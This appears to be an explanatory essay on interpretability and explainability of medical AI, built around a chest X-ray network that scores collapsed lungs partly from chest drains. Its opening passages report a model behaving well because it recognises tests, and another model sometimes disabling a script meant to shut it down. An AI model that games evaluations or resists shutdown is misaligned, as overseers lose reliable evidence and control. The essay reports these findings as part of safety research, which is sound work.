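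One reader objected that full human understanding is impossible because models absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Answering a single question with certainty would be no easier, since one would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. This is a strong objection to requiring complete understanding before using a model, but a weaker one to the research, because Gao's tests can show improvement long before anyone reaches complete understanding.

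Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out the pragmatic alternative in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team no longer aims for complete reverse-engineering, and it attributes the field's useful results so far to "highly-incomplete but useful understanding". It now judges most work by proxy tasks, which researchers can attempt on current models to measure progress towards a more important goal. It made this change partly because better reconstruction scores in its own work on SAEs had not shown whether the method was useful.

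The team's leading example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations associated with recognising tests and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. This showed that the original result was unreliable, without anyone having to explain how the model recognises a test. But 8% is the rate for an altered model, and without a fuller explanation it is hard to say how often the unaltered model would misbehave in ordinary use.

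Pragmatic researchers also study a model's behavior without looking inside it when that is enough. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

A proxy task can mislead researchers who optimise for it too closely. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly states an intention to lie. The detector would do very well on a test made up of such cases but miss more careful deception. The team does not rule out that the ambitious approach could succeed with more time, and some of its members would give basic science a larger share of the effort.

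### What would count as success

Barez and colleagues describe six orientations in current research, each with its own measures of success. Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability are two of them, and the other four differ mainly in what they study or who does the explaining.

| Orientation | Aim | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make models safer without a complete account | Good performance on proxy tasks |
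| Ambitious | Understand the model's causal mechanisms completely | Faithful explanations that can predict the model's activations |
| Developmental | Explain how representations and mechanisms form in training | Measurable signs of transitions that match the formation of mechanisms |
| Across time | Predict and control behaviour through training | Accurate forecasts and effective changes to training |
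| Introspective | Get models to explain themselves | Self-reports that match the mechanisms |
| Automated | Find and explain parts at scale | Broad coverage with reliable, faithful explanations |

The orientations overlap. Barez and colleagues note that Gao's work on sparse models has an ambitious goal and a practical method, which is to change how engineers build a model. They think this may turn out to be a separate, engineering orientation.

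For the X-ray network, a pragmatic researcher could claim success if suppressing the drain direction made the network better at detecting untreated pneumothorax in patients from a new hospital. This would be a real benefit even if no one had discovered the pacemaker pathway. An ambitious researcher would want an account from which she could calculate the network's internal states, and would test it by replacing the real states with the calculated ones. If the scores for patients with pacemakers then changed, she would know that her account was incomplete.

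Neither test protects those patients unless the test set includes their X-rays and someone examines their results separately. For a hospital that only wants to repair a known fault, the pragmatic test is more relevant because it measures whether the repair works. Assurance that the network has no other dangerous shortcut requires something closer to the ambitious goal, which no current method can achieve for a large model.

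## Establish what clinical ethics wants explained

A hospital may ask how the X-ray network reached a score because it is looking for shortcuts. The patient, the radiologist, the developer and a court may ask too, each for a different purpose. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) examined these demands against Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice. It concluded that all four require explainability.

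That conclusion is hard to apply because the paper uses "explainability" to mean several things: a ranking of the inputs that matter most overall, an account of one patient's result, and a doctor's description of how the system learned. A person could receive one of these and still lack the one she needs.

### Causes and justifying reasons

*The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) starts from the philosopher John Passmore's view that an explanation has to remove a particular puzzlement. If an adult asks why Jones died, "all men are mortal" doesn't help, because she already knows that.

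In medicine, people who ask "why?" may want causes or justifying reasons. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, imagine someone who, purely out of dislike, reports a colleague for stealing office supplies. The theft justifies the report even though dislike caused it. Similarly, a chest drain on a patient's X-ray may cause a model to give a high pneumothorax score, but the edge of the collapsed lung, also visible on the X-ray, justifies the diagnosis.

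The cause of the score still matters if the radiologist uses the score as evidence. A score that rose because of the drain is weak evidence of whether the lung is still collapsed, so it gives her little reason to treat. If she relies instead on the lung edge she can see for herself, the cause of the score doesn't affect whether the treatment is right.

### Seven demands

| Demand | Who is owed the explanation | What needs explaining | When | Moral ground |
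|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed consent | The patient | The procedure, its risks and alternatives, and the part AI played in the recommendation | Before the procedure | Autonomy |
| Why this diagnosis or treatment? | A patient who asks | The evidence for the conclusion and against the alternatives | When the patient hears it, or later | Autonomy |
| Conflicting advice | The clinician | What the system based its advice on | Before acting on the advice | Beneficence and professional integrity |
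| Error and bias | Developers, hospitals and regulators, on patients' behalf | What drives the output, and for whom it fails | Before use and throughout it | Non-maleficence and justice |
| Allocation | Everyone who needs the resource, and the public | The rule for setting priorities and the factors that decided a case | When adopting the rule, and when refusing someone | Procedural fairness |
| Contesting a decision | A patient who thinks it is wrong | The grounds of the decision and how to have it reviewed | While it can still be changed | Protection from harm and unfair treatment |
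| Responsibility | The injured patient or family, and any investigator | How the harm came about and who could have prevented it | After the harm | Accountability |

### Informed consent

Consent is valid only if the patient understands what a procedure involves and what its risks are, and if nobody puts undue pressure on her. Amann and colleagues compare AI with an MRI scan. The patient doesn't need every detail of either, but should know the core principles and especially the risks. They argue that doctors can't provide this for an opaque system. But the minimum they propose covers only what the system takes in, what it produces, and how it learned from examples. A doctor could explain that much about a network whose inner workings nobody understands.

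Suppose a doctor proposes a chest drain mainly because the network has flagged an X-ray. The patient should hear what the drain is for, what can go wrong, whether it would be safe to wait, and how far to trust the flag. In the 2019 study, 40% of the flagged images that showed no drain were false alarms, and most people would want to know that before agreeing to one.

Autonomy also requires that patients can act on their own values. A system designed to maximise survival may recommend a treatment to someone who cares more about avoiding suffering, and Amann and colleagues want patients to be able to discover this mismatch. Choosing the X-ray network's threshold also involves a value judgement, because lowering it finds more collapsed lungs but sends more healthy people for further tests.

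Amann and colleagues report that there is no ethical consensus on whether doctors must always disclose that they used an opaque system. They warn that a patient who finds out afterwards may reasonably ask for an explanation that the doctor can't give.

### A patient's question about the diagnosis

Many patients accept a diagnosis without asking for an explanation. Those who do ask may want to know why the doctor thinks they have the condition, what else she considered, what the AI advised, why she followed it, or who developed it. Ploug and Holm trace such questions to three kinds of puzzlement:

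- Uncertainty: the patient faces a serious decision and wants to know how well supported the diagnosis is.
- Surprise: the patient expected something else and wants to know why it has been ruled out.
- Suspicion: the patient thinks something may be wrong with the process or the people behind it.

A man with chest pain who feared a heart attack may be surprised to hear that his lung has collapsed. He needs a contrastive answer, one that explains why the diagnosis is a collapsed lung rather than a heart attack. For example, the X-ray shows the edge of the lung, and tests of his heart were normal. A list of what the network responds to would not tell him why the doctor has ruled out a heart attack. If he is suspicious because he has read that some medical AI is racially biased, he needs to know whether anyone tested this network on patients like him.

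An explanation can be adequate even when a deeper one exists. Ploug and Holm give the example of a patient who asks why he has lung cancer and is told that it is probably because he smoked heavily for decades. He doesn't need an account of the mutations in his cells. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) similarly hold in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* that physicians need enough causal detail to justify an intervention, while patients need an account in everyday language that connects their symptoms to causes they can understand.

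Ploug and Holm also argue that XAI methods mostly describe how a system classifies in general, rather than why it reached a particular patient's result. This is too sweeping, since LIME and saliency maps explain single outputs. But Ploug and Holm are right that the patient usually receives an account that has been simplified twice, because the method simplifies the network and the clinician then simplifies the method's result. An honest clinician would have to say that the account may not accurately reflect how the system works.

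### Advice that conflicts with a clinician's judgement

Most arguments for transparency concern what doctors owe patients. Lim and colleagues argue that transparency also matters for the doctor, because it allows critical engagement. The doctor examines why a system made its recommendation, considers how those reasons bear on her own view, and keeps or changes her view on that basis. In one of their cases, a doctor prefers one treatment and the system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this, learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked, and changes her mind.

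The same disagreement with an opaque system puts her in a dilemma. If the system is more accurate than doctors, keeping to her own judgement is likely to be worse for the patient. If she defers, she abandons her judgement without knowing what was wrong with it, which Lim and colleagues regard as a harm to her integrity. Amann and colleagues also warn of defensive medicine, in which doctors follow the machine to avoid blame.

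Suppose a radiologist thinks a lung has fully re-expanded, but the network still flags the image. If she learns that the score depends on a drain left in place, she can set the flag aside. If it depends on a faint line near the top of the lung, she can look there again. She needs to know what caused the score. A plausible argument for the diagnosis, produced afterwards, would not tell her whether it was the drain or the line.

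Lim and colleagues consider whether such an argument might be enough. They compare a system that writes justifications for any output to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. The rhetorician could defend a bad decision as convincingly as a good one, so his arguments shouldn't increase anyone's confidence in her decisions. Lim and colleagues accept that a system that could recognise unjustified decisions would be valuable, but it would have to do more than defend whatever another model recommended.

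They claim only that critical engagement gives hospitals some reason to prefer transparent systems, though greater accuracy could outweigh that reason. Critical engagement depends on explanations that closely match the model and that clinicians can use. Lim and colleagues cite work by Jabbour and colleagues in which explanations did not improve outcomes when clinicians failed to understand what the explanations implied. Other studies they cite found that only some types of explanation reduced over-reliance on automated systems, and only for some kinds of task. Amann and colleagues point out that doctors will also rarely have time to analyse a disagreement in depth.

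### Detecting error and bias

Developers and hospitals need to know about causes for a different reason: to find faults before they harm anyone. Amann and colleagues describe a network that identified high-risk patients from X-rays very well at Mount Sinai hospital and much worse elsewhere. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine the hospital used for intensive care patients. An explanation showing that the model relied on the machine would have exposed the error before clinical testing.

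Amann and colleagues base this demand on non-maleficence. They argue that anyone who could make a system less opaque but doesn't is knowingly weakening a doctor's ability to catch its mistakes. They expect explanations to help mainly with systematic errors, such as those caused by unrepresentative training data, because random errors have no pattern to find.

When systematic errors fall on one group, justice is also at stake. Suppose that people in a poor district usually have their X-ray before any treatment, while patients at a specialist centre often arrive with a drain. A network that relies on drains would miss more collapsed lungs in the poor district, even with no information about income. Images can also contain information that nobody meant to give the network. Lim and colleagues cite a study by Gichoya and colleagues in which AI models could detect a patient's race from medical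 images, although trained professionals could not. A radiologist looking at the same images therefore could not tell that race had influenced a score.

### Fair allocation of scarce resources

When resources are scarce, a patient can have grounds for complaint even if a prediction is correct. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, distinguish justice in outcomes from procedural justice. Accuracy matters most for outcomes, because it helps doctors get the greatest benefit from limited resources. Procedural justice requires that people can check how a decision was reached, that irrelevant factors did not influence it, and that someone answers for it. Rueda and colleagues connect this to Norman Daniels' idea of accountability for reasonableness, which holds that fair priority-setting needs public reasons and a way to revise decisions.

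Their main example is liver transplantation. Many countries have ranked patients by their risk of dying while they wait, using a score calculated from three blood measurements. A newer British system uses 28 variables, 7 about the donor and 21 about the recipient, but each has a linear effect, so one can still see its weight. Neural networks may better predict how a particular liver will do in a particular patient, but they don't show the weight of each variable. Even if developers leave out a patient's ethnicity or home address, the network may reconstruct it from other data. A patient who loses a place on the list, and may die as a result, could not find out whether the network had done this.

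Rueda and colleagues do not reject opaque systems altogether. They find them less troubling for setting an order of access than for rationing, as long as everyone eventually gets the resource. But this difference depends on whether the delay itself does harm. A hospital might use the X-ray network to decide which images a radiologist reads first. The radiologist would eventually read every image, but a patient with an untreated pneumothorax could die while waiting, so a low place in the queue may amount to a refusal for that patient.

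Evidence about public attitudes counts somewhat against the view of Rueda and colleagues. They report that when people had to choose between accuracy and interpretability for allocating scarce treatments, they tended to choose accuracy. Most members of citizens' juries made a similar choice for kidney transplants. Rueda and colleagues reply that majority preferences matter for public trust but do not settle an ethical question.

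A rejected patient may also be asking two separate questions, what caused their low score and why the people with the highest scores should go first. The second question calls for a justification of the policy, which only the people who adopted it can give.

### Contesting a decision and finding who is responsible

A suspicious patient may think the decision is wrong and want it changed. Ploug and Holm argue that patients need more than explainability to contest a decision effectively, possibly including a right to a second opinion. If the network finds no pneumothorax in a woman who is still short of breath, she needs another radiologist to look at the image soon. Her symptoms are her grounds for contesting the result, and she shouldn't have to understand the network before anyone takes them seriously.

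But she does need to know that the network played a part, or she may not realise there is anything to contest. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for explanations that let people challenge AI decisions effectively. This is a useful test because it rules out explanations that are accurate but give the person nothing to act on.

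If the woman's lung was in fact collapsed and she dies, her family will want to know how it happened and who was responsible. Rueda and colleagues argue that understanding the causal steps behind an output helps people trace responsibility for it. They also warn that companies that escape accountability will have an incentive to build programs that are increasingly hard to understand.

The steps inside the network are only part of that history. Perhaps the developer never labelled drains, the hospital never checked the results for untreated patients, and the doctor relied on the score without looking at the image. Whether any of them is to blame depends on what they knew, what they should have checked and what they could have done. To blame the hospital, for example, an investigator would need to show that its staff could have discovered the weakness. An explanation can also help the family,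 because people often need one before they can claim compensation, as the Austrian social ministry notes in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025).

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act divides these duties among several articles. Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must also describe the system's accuracy and known limitations. Article 14, on human oversight, requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override its output. Both articles protect patients indirectly, through the hospital and its staff, and neither gives patients a right to an explanation.

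AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs a third-party conformity assessment, meaning a check by an outside body. A network that diagnoses pneumothorax is normally a device and needs this check, but some low-risk medical software does not. AI built into a device is not a safety component if it has no safety function, such as software that only makes a scanner more convenient to use. Annex III of the Act also lists high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage, decisions on eligibility for public healthcare, and risk assessment for health insurance.

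Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives patients a right of their own. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices or safety components of them. So a patient could not use Article 86 to ask about a network that helps a radiologist make a diagnosis, but might be able to if an emergency department used the same network for triage.

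In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act and postponed most duties for high-risk systems. The business federation FEDIL lists medical devices under the latest date:

| | Medical devices that need third-party assessment | Annex III uses, such as emergency triage |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | From 2 August 2028 | From 2 December 2027 |
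| Article 86 | Not covered, unless also an Annex III use | Apparently since 2 August 2026 |

The last entry is uncertain. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the postponement concerns obligations in Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date seems not to have moved. But the rules that define high-risk systems are in Chapter III, so a hospital could argue that nobody can use the right until those rules apply.

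The duties for medical devices may also narrow before they start. The final regulation keeps medical devices within the Act but lets the European Commission limit particular requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. During the negotiations, the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations omnibus on AI* (2026) recorded no support among member states for largely exempting sectors such as medical devices.

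The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, already gives people a separate right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. This right mainly covers decisions made without real human involvement, so it is less likely to apply when a radiologist makes the diagnosis.

### What US law requires

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation helps determine whether software needs regulation as a medical device at all. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

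1. It does not analyse medical images or certain signals.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, is the current guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on how it interprets these conditions. As the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the FDA regulates software as a device if it fails these conditions, but failing them does not make the software illegal.

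According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends satisfying the fourth condition by stating the software's intended use, the patients it is for and the inputs it requires, and by describing in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. None of this requires explaining what happens inside a network.

Time pressure can also prevent independent review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA now considers time pressure under the fourth condition but has not said which decisions are time-critical. Suppose a program reads a radiologist's written report and the patient's record, and recommends whether to insert a drain. It might be exempt when it advises on a small, stable pneumothorax at a clinic, but probably not in an emergency department, where a doctor may have only minutes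 to decide.

The X-ray network fails the first condition because it analyses images, so the FDA would regulate it as a device no matter how well a radiologist could review the basis for its scores.

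## Ask whether proven accuracy can replace explanation

Regulators can approve a drug because trials show it is safe and effective, even if nobody knows how it works. If equally good trials showed that an opaque network detects collapsed lungs accurately, it would not be obvious why doctors should also need an explanation of the network.

### Lithium and other unexplained treatments

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument in 2019. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (Chan, 2023) treats it as the best objection to demanding explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for decades, and researchers still can't say why it works. London thinks such cases are common, because medicine's knowledge of causes is so incomplete that doctors often learn that a treatment works long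 before they learn why.

Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They developed more cancers and died at a higher rate than the control group, so the researchers stopped the trial early.

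London therefore wants hospitals to judge a model by the standards they apply to other treatments. According to Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, this would preferably mean randomised trials, with each model used only for the task on which it has been shown to work.

A well-known case shows both the appeal of this rule and a difficulty with it. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia assigned patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. But a hospital that used the score to decide whom to admit would have sent home people who badly needed treatment. London rightly blames the use of the score, which nobody had validated for deciding who needs care. But a trial of that use could have withheld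 intensive care from people with asthma. Once Caruana's team knew how the model treated asthma, they could see the danger without such a trial.

### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base their case on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right. On this view, a nurse can trust a thermometer without knowing how it works. As Grote summarises their account, four kinds of evidence can show that a model is reliable:

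- verification and validation
- tests of whether its results are robust
- its record of success and failure in use
- expert knowledge

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't provide this trust. Suppose a program produces a heatmap that seems to show which part of an X-ray a network relies on. The program may itself be opaque and may miss something that matters to the network, so a doctor needs a reason to believe the heatmap. Using a second program to explain the first would raise the same problem.

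This is a good argument against accepting a heatmap because it looks right, but it does not show that explanations cannot be tested. Suppose an engineer edits the drain out of 500 X-rays and the pneumothorax score falls in 480 of them. She has evidence that the drain affects the score, even if she does not understand the program that first suggested this. Reliabilists should accept a well-tested explanation for the same reason they accept a well-tested diagnosis.

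Grote objects that the account sets too low a standard. The account defines a reliable model as one that is more likely to be correct than an unreliable one. If a hospital's old model was right 55% of the time, a new one that was right 60% of the time could count as reliable. The account would need to specify how accurate and robust a medical model has to be.

Even a very reliable model doesn't settle what a doctor should do. She may be justified in believing that a lung has partly collapsed and still have to decide with the patient whether to insert a drain or wait. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliable knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for justified action. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between believing and acting in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons to fear such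 algorithms.

### Why evidence for a drug transfers better

London's comparison works only if a hospital can learn as much from a trial of a model as from a trial of a drug. Grote doubts that it can. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, doctors often expect its results to hold elsewhere, though philosophers dispute how far this is justified. But a model may do much worse at another hospital in the same city because the patients, the cameras or the labelling differ. Emma Beede and colleagues studied a model that detects diabetic eye disease and had outperformed specialists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that the model couldn't grade.

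A change in patients can have the same effect. Suppose that the X-ray network finds 90% of collapsed lungs when a drain is present and 60% when there isn't one. In a test set where 80% of the cases have a drain, it finds

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

In an emergency department where only 10% have one, the same network finds

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 60% = 63%

Drug effects vary between patients too, but they don't depend on which camera the hospital bought.

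Each hospital could test the model on its own patients. This would reveal the fall to 63%, but not its cause, and it might miss a fault that affected only a small group. To test a group separately, someone first has to think of it, and few hospitals would think to compare patients by the position of their shoulders. Alex DeGrave and colleagues found that many models for detecting Covid-19 on chest X-rays relied on shoulder position, text printed on the image or the image's edges.

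A hospital can therefore use an explanation to decide which tests to run. But Grote points out that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new places. Developers could in principle train a model on data so varied that it would hardly ever meet an unfamiliar case, but privacy rules limit the sharing of medical data, and the data contain too many misleading clues for developers to remove them all.

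### What a doctor owes a patient

Chan answers the lithium argument by saying that a doctor who can't explain how lithium works can still explain why she recommends it. The patient has unstable moods, and she can look up how many people the drug helped in trials and whether they resembled him. When an opaque system recommends a treatment, she may know how often the system is right but not which facts about this patient led to the recommendation.

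In *Machine learning in medicine*, Yoon, Torrance and Scheinerman (2021) also distinguish why a doctor recommends a treatment from why it works. They note that patients and doctors who decide together usually need to discuss the reasons for the recommendation. This partly supports London, because doctors can discuss those reasons well without knowing how the treatment works.

Chan claims that doctors can't give effective and respectful care unless they can explain their diagnoses and recommendations. A patient may refuse to believe upsetting news until someone answers his doubts. When choosing between treatments, he needs to know why the doctor favours one. Explanation may also help him continue treatment despite side effects. Chan cites evidence that patients keep to their treatment better when doctors answer all their questions.

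Chan allows two exceptions. A doctor may use an opaque system as a "co-pilot" if she can confirm its suggestion herself, much as a writer can see that a spellchecker is right. She may also use one for a patient whose situation is desperate, with his consent and under conditions like those for experimental treatments.

The co-pilot exception covers much of what the X-ray network would do, since a radiologist can look for the edge of the lung herself. It doesn't cover systems that are useful because they find what doctors can't. Grote describes a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from very many variables. Under Chan's rule, doctors often couldn't act on such a prediction, even if trials had shown that doing so saved lives. That seems too strict. A doctor could tell the patient that the system has been right about nine in ten people like him, and that she doesn't know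 which of his results mattered most. She could say more about lithium, but he would still have a reason he could weigh.

### Accurate systems and the people who use them

Patients benefit from an accurate system only if somebody acts well on its output. Grote warns that more accurate diagnoses may not improve patients' health. One reason is algorithmic aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when following it would lead to better decisions. This is most common among experts, people who have seen the system make a mistake, and people who find the system opaque.

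Suppose that doctors working alone are right in 80% of cases. They have an opaque system that is right in 95%, but they follow it only half the time, regardless of whether it is right. Their accuracy is then

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%

If a system they understood better were right in only 90% of cases, but they followed it nine times in ten, their accuracy would be

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 89%

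These figures are invented, and better training might persuade doctors to trust the opaque system. But the example shows that the more accurate system is not always better for patients. London's proposal allows for this, because he wants trials to measure results for patients as well as accuracy. Such trials would have to include the clinicians who will use the system.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin questions whether hospitals need to give up accuracy to get models people can understand. She argues that such models often perform as well as neural networks, particularly when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure. Images are harder, because a single pixel means little. Grote doubts that simple models will be feasible for many clinical purposes and thinks networks with some interpretable parts are more promising. Alina Barnett and colleagues built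 one such network, which examines mammograms with a form of the case-based reasoning that radiologists use. So a hospital shouldn't assume that it has to trade accuracy for interpretability, or that it can always have both.

### Reasons owed to the public

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues on political grounds that when a decision affects people's vital interests, those responsible must be able to give reasons that the public can examine. Maclure thinks this requirement holds even though human judgement is often opaque too, because courts and government agencies have procedures that produce public reasons for human decisions, and Maclure sees nothing comparable for an opaque algorithm.

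But institutions already have procedures for judging things they can't explain. Regulators review trials, health services compare costs and benefits, and professional bodies set standards of care. The public reason for using lithium is that it works and its risks are acceptable, and these institutions could give the same reason for an opaque network.

This is a good reply when the question is whether to adopt a system, but a weaker one when the decision is about one person. A patient whom a network ranked too low to receive a liver transplant would not learn why from knowing that the network had passed its trials.

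Yoon and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that interpretability affects who is accountable, even when the model's accuracy is the same. Despite doing well in testing, a model mistakes Covid-19 for a cold, and a doctor sends home a patient who needed a ventilator. The doctor is more to blame if she fully understood the model's faulty reasoning than if she had no way to understand it.

The US exemption for software whose recommendations a professional can independently review may not always work in patients' favour. Yoon and colleagues suggest that it may shift responsibility from the developer to the doctor. A developer could then gain from providing an explanation that busy doctors have no time to use.

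### The dispute over approximate explanations

The explanations that accompany medical AI are often post hoc approximations, such as LIME surrogates and saliency maps. Hatherley and colleagues defend them against several critics. Rudin argues that they must be wrong, because an explanation completely faithful to a model would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. Boris Babic and colleagues call them "fool's gold", saying they satisfy doctors' wish to engage with a system without helping them understand it. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam object that explaining an output does not justify accepting it.

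Rudin's argument would rule out explanations that are true but incomplete. "The score falls if the drain is missing" can be true of a network without reproducing everything the network computes. The explanation's value to a radiologist depends on whether it includes the fault she needs to know about, and the same is true of a language model's stated reasons.

Hatherley and colleagues argue that an approximation can still be useful if it helps people predict what a model will do. They cite a study by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. They also think explanations can help clinicians justify decisions when combined with information about who built the system, how well it performs, and what its developers did to avoid bias. A radiologist might defend overruling a model's flag by saying that the heatmap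 was brightest over the drain and that the developer had reported poor results for such images.

They add that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match the process that produced the experts' judgements. But the comparison is limited because an expert, unlike a heatmap, can answer further questions about her reasons and take responsibility for them.

Hatherley and colleagues themselves note that a justification that isn't the real reason is a poor guide to later decisions. A manager who says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money, but is really worried about his own role, would still reject it if the money became available. Similarly, a heatmap that highlights the lung edge is a poor guide to the model's later scores if the drain is what raised the score.

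### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

The strongest experimental support in this defence comes from a 2024 study by Julian Senoner and colleagues. Radiologists used an AI system to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the system's output alone. The maps made them more likely both to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

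In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised test of a harder case, in which the system was biased. They gave 457 clinicians in the United States written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. A standard model's predictions raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when they came with explanations. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations. Explanations therefore reduced the loss by only about two points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

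Other studies suggest that people can find explanations reassuring without using them to check the system. Hatherley and colleagues describe a study by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which placebic explanations, which give no insight into a recommendation, could produce about as much trust as genuine ones. Mor Vered and colleagues found that explanations sometimes increased automation bias, in which people accept a system's output instead of looking for information themselves.

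Simpler models are not a complete solution either. According to Grote, even quite simple interpretable models give people too much information to process, which makes faults hard to detect.

Differences in the type of error may partly explain why the saliency maps helped in one study while explanations did so little against bias in the other. A map that highlights healthy tissue can alert a radiologist that the system has mistaken that tissue for a lesion. If the map highlights a drain beside the edge of a collapsed lung, she may take this as confirmation that the system has found the lung edge. Grote points out that saliency maps show clinicians where to look but not what to see. The two studies also used different tasks and participants, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

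How a hospital presents an explanation could also matter. Hatherley and colleagues recommend "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an output. For instance, the software could make a radiologist wait thirty seconds or record her own diagnosis before it showed her the network's. Her recorded diagnosis would also show whether the network had changed her mind. But both measures take time, and the delay could harm a patient with an untreated pneumothorax.

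### Demands that accuracy does not meet

Suppose trials had shown the X-ray network to be accurate for every relevant group of patients at the hospital that uses it, when used by that hospital's radiologists. Such proof would meet most of the demand to detect error and bias. The hospital would still need to check the network whenever its patients or equipment changed, but it wouldn't have to understand the network to do so.

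Proven accuracy would help less when the network and a radiologist disagree. Suppose the network classifies 95% of images correctly and the radiologist 90%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Only the network is right in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of cases, and only the radiologist is right in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. The network is therefore right in 9.5 / 14, or about 68%, of their disagreements. If the radiologist always deferred, she would be wrong in almost a third of these cases, so she has good reason to want to know what the network responded to in the image, or to ask a colleague to look at the image.

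Accuracy figures would make a diagnosis more credible to a patient who doubts it and help him decide whether to consent to a drain, but they would not replace the clinical evidence or the discussion of risks and alternatives.

The demands for fair allocation, a way to contest decisions and an account of responsibility hardly depend on accuracy. The first concerns the rule for setting priorities, the second concerns the procedure for review, and the third concerns what people did or failed to do.

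People can meet several of these demands without explaining the network, as long as someone can give reasons and answer for the decision. This supports the position of *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides. It finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. A radiologist who uses an opaque network can still point to the edge of the lung and take responsibility for her diagnosis. If the network made the diagnosis alone, the hospital would have to arrange for someone else to give reasons and take responsibility.

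## Examine what has been found inside medical models

People can take responsibility for a diagnosis without explaining the network that helped to make it, but a hospital that suspects the network relies on a shortcut still has to find out what information the network uses. Researchers have begun to look inside models that process medical images and clinical notes. These studies can show that information is present in the activations, that it affects the output, or that changing it improves results on real patients' data. A hospital that wants to repair a model needs evidence that the change improves results, which is the hardest of the three to get.

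### A diagnosis between the symptoms and the question

One of the attribution graphs that Lindsey and colleagues made for Claude 3.5 Haiku concerns a diagnosis. They described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked for one other symptom that a doctor should ask about, and the model answered "visual disturbances". That is a good question if the doctor suspects pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that raises blood pressure and can damage the liver and other organs. Neither the prompt nor the answer named the condition.

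In the graph, features for the pregnancy and the symptoms led to features for pre-eclampsia, which led to features for its other signs, such as visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Weaker features represented gallbladder and bile duct diseases, which can cause similar pain. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the pre-eclampsia features in the original model, it produced a question about decreased appetite instead, a symptom that fits a gallbladder problem better.

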